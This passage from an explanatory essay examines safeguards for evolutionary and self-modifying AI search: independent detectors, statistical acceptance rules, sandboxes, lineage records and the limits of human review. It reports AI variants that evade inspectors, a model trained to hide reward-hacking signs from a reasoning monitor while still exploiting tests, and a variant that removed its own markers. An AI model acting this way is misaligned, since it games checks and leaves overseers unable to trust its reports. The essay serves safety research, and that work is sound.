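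Meanwhile, the number of flags would have fallen from 90 to almost none, just as it would if the problem had been solved. Variants can evade the inspector without representing it. For example, the self-copying programs that evolved to copy slowly only when a test was running were too simple to represent a test. Language models could speed up the process if they are given information about which earlier variants the inspector rejected and why.

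A similar effect has appeared in reinforcement learning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. The trained model learned to omit these signs but kept exploiting the tests. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against applying strong optimisation pressure to a model's written reasoning. Their training adjusted one model, whereas evolutionary search selects among variants, but in both cases the pressure falls only on behaviour that the detector can identify.

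Developers can reduce the risk that a search learns to evade its detector by keeping at least one other detector whose results never affect selection. If this independent detector flags more candidates while the one used for selection flags fewer, the search is probably learning to evade the one used for selection. Developers can then stop the run and repair the evaluator. If they repeatedly restart until the independent detector stops flagging candidates, they are selecting on its results too, although much more slowly.

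### Accepting changes only on strong evidence

A search that tests hundreds of changes will adopt some useless or harmful ones by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing its test, 40 of them have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a rule that limits this risk over the whole life of a system. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test, in these steps:

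1. The system picks a promising change, using whatever data it likes.
2. It freezes the current version, the changed version, the score and the test procedure.
3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget before seeing any results.
4. It tests both versions on fresh cases and adopts the change only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved amount.
5. It records the amount as spent, even if the change fails.

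One way to divide a total budget δ is to give the k-th test

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These amounts never total more than 5%, however many tests follow. If each test is valid, the chance that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%.

Suppose the two versions give different results on 20 cases, and the changed version is right on 15 of them. If neither version were better, a result at least this good would occur about 2.1% of the time. This result passes the first test but not the second.

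The guarantee requires many test cases. A conservative formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 8,100 paired cases on the first test, and 13,100 on the tenth, for an 80% chance of accepting a true improvement of 5 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its agents on at most 200 tasks. A less cautious search needs far fewer cases but makes many more mistakes. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, Wu and colleagues let the system adopt any change that looked better on eight paired cases, and 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

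More importantly, the guarantee covers only the declared score, not harm in general. The AFlow workflow that solved more programming problems but refused fewer malicious requests could pass such a test, because it really was better at programming. To limit harm, developers would have to include safety in the declared score or require a separate safety test.

A separate test also needs a carefully chosen baseline. Wu and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues on updating medical prediction models, which describes "bio-creep", where small losses accumulate because a rule lets each new version be slightly worse than the last. With an allowance of one percentage point per update, a refusal rate could fall from 99% to 79% in 20 approved updates. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the decline.

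The rule also depends on the protected boundary, which must prevent the system from rewriting the test, seeing the fresh cases in advance or resetting the count of budget used by restarting. If developers change the score, earlier approvals do not carry over to the new one.

### Sandboxes, lineage records and rollback

Sandboxes limit the damage a variant can do before anyone has evaluated it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computation. A sandbox doesn't remove faults from the code, however, so any variant that developers deploy will still have them.

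Lineage records help developers find such faults. Zhang and colleagues logged and published every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and score. Gong and colleagues recommend linking each accepted update to its source, the evidence for it, whoever approved it, any change in permissions and everything that later depends on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the record of code changes revealed the variant that had removed its markers.

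Rolling back an unsafe update is harder than restoring an old file. For example, deleting an unsafe skill doesn't change a model that developers have already trained on records of the skill's use. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend tracing everything derived from an unsafe update, isolating or retesting it, and continuing to test after the repair in case the fault returns. If lineage records are incomplete, developers can't be sure they have found every affected descendant. Restoring the software also can't undo what an agent has already done in the physical world.

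Even experts struggle to keep track of their changes. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve created dozens of slightly different experiments and found it hard to tell them apart. One asked for a tree of the modifications and a better way to restore earlier versions.

### Whether human review can keep up

Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit or interpret them. They expect safeguards such as sandboxing and controlled evaluation to become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They see the central problem as deciding how much to trust a system when people can't check everything it does, more than as obtaining absolute guarantees.

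Evolutionary search can already produce more code than people can practically review. An AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. One person would need about 21 working weeks to spend five minutes on each of 10,000 programs. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve instead looked at score charts, pictures of the results and short summaries written by a model. These helped them judge progress, but summaries, like evaluators, can miss exploits.

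Evolved code can also become harder to read. Late in their search, Kramár and colleagues found strange comments in the best programs about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". They thought the likely cause was one of their own prompts, which asked the model for crazy ideas.

Reviewers can save time by reading only the lineage of the variant they plan to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 variants in about two weeks, or about six a day, so its developers could have read every change. Review gets harder as searches speed up and lineages lengthen. Progress in the *Hyperagents* experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, so they do not show the runaway pace that the paper warns of.

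### Open-ended search and predictability

Most of these safeguards assume that developers know what they want and can score it. An open-ended search has no fixed end point and is meant to keep producing new and interesting things, as biological evolution does. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain such a search without losing its creativity.

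They distinguish what the experimenter hopes for, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search, the reward follows almost directly from the hope, as when a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. This indirect link is harder to control, and small early changes may have large, unpredictable effects later.

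Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it makes many discoveries, including some dangerous ones. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which prevents some harm but greatly slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best arrangement between the two. They suggest that open-ended searches may have large-scale regularities that would make them easier to steer, but they find mixed evidence from biology on whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again.

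Ecoffet and colleagues also offer a reason not to want complete control. Much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, would disappear if humans pursued only reproduction. People became able to question the aims that evolution gave them, and the researchers suggest that it may be desirable for AI agents to do the same. The comparison offers limited reassurance. People approve of the values humans ended up with partly because they hold those values, and an AI system that departed from its original aims might arrive at values that nobody else shares.

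Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, put more weight on the loss of control. An open-ended system's objectives can change throughout its life, so earlier guidance may stop working and people have to keep updating it. They also argue that the system's values can emerge from interactions among its agents, models and tools, without anyone specifying them.

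In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue for building these systems, but they too treat solutions to the safety problems as minimum requirements. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how the system is designed. This is compatible with the demand that safety come before deployment, since researchers could develop both in a laboratory and release nothing until the safeguards worked.

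The choice of what to search for affects some safeguards more than others. Sandboxes, permissions and lineage records can work with any choice, but a statistical acceptance rule needs a fixed score, and a held-out test needs a definition of success set in advance. *Hyperagents* keeps its tasks, evaluation and main selection rule fixed, so it can still use all of these safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe letting agents modify their own selection and evaluation as a promising next step, but that would make the protected parts of the loop editable again.
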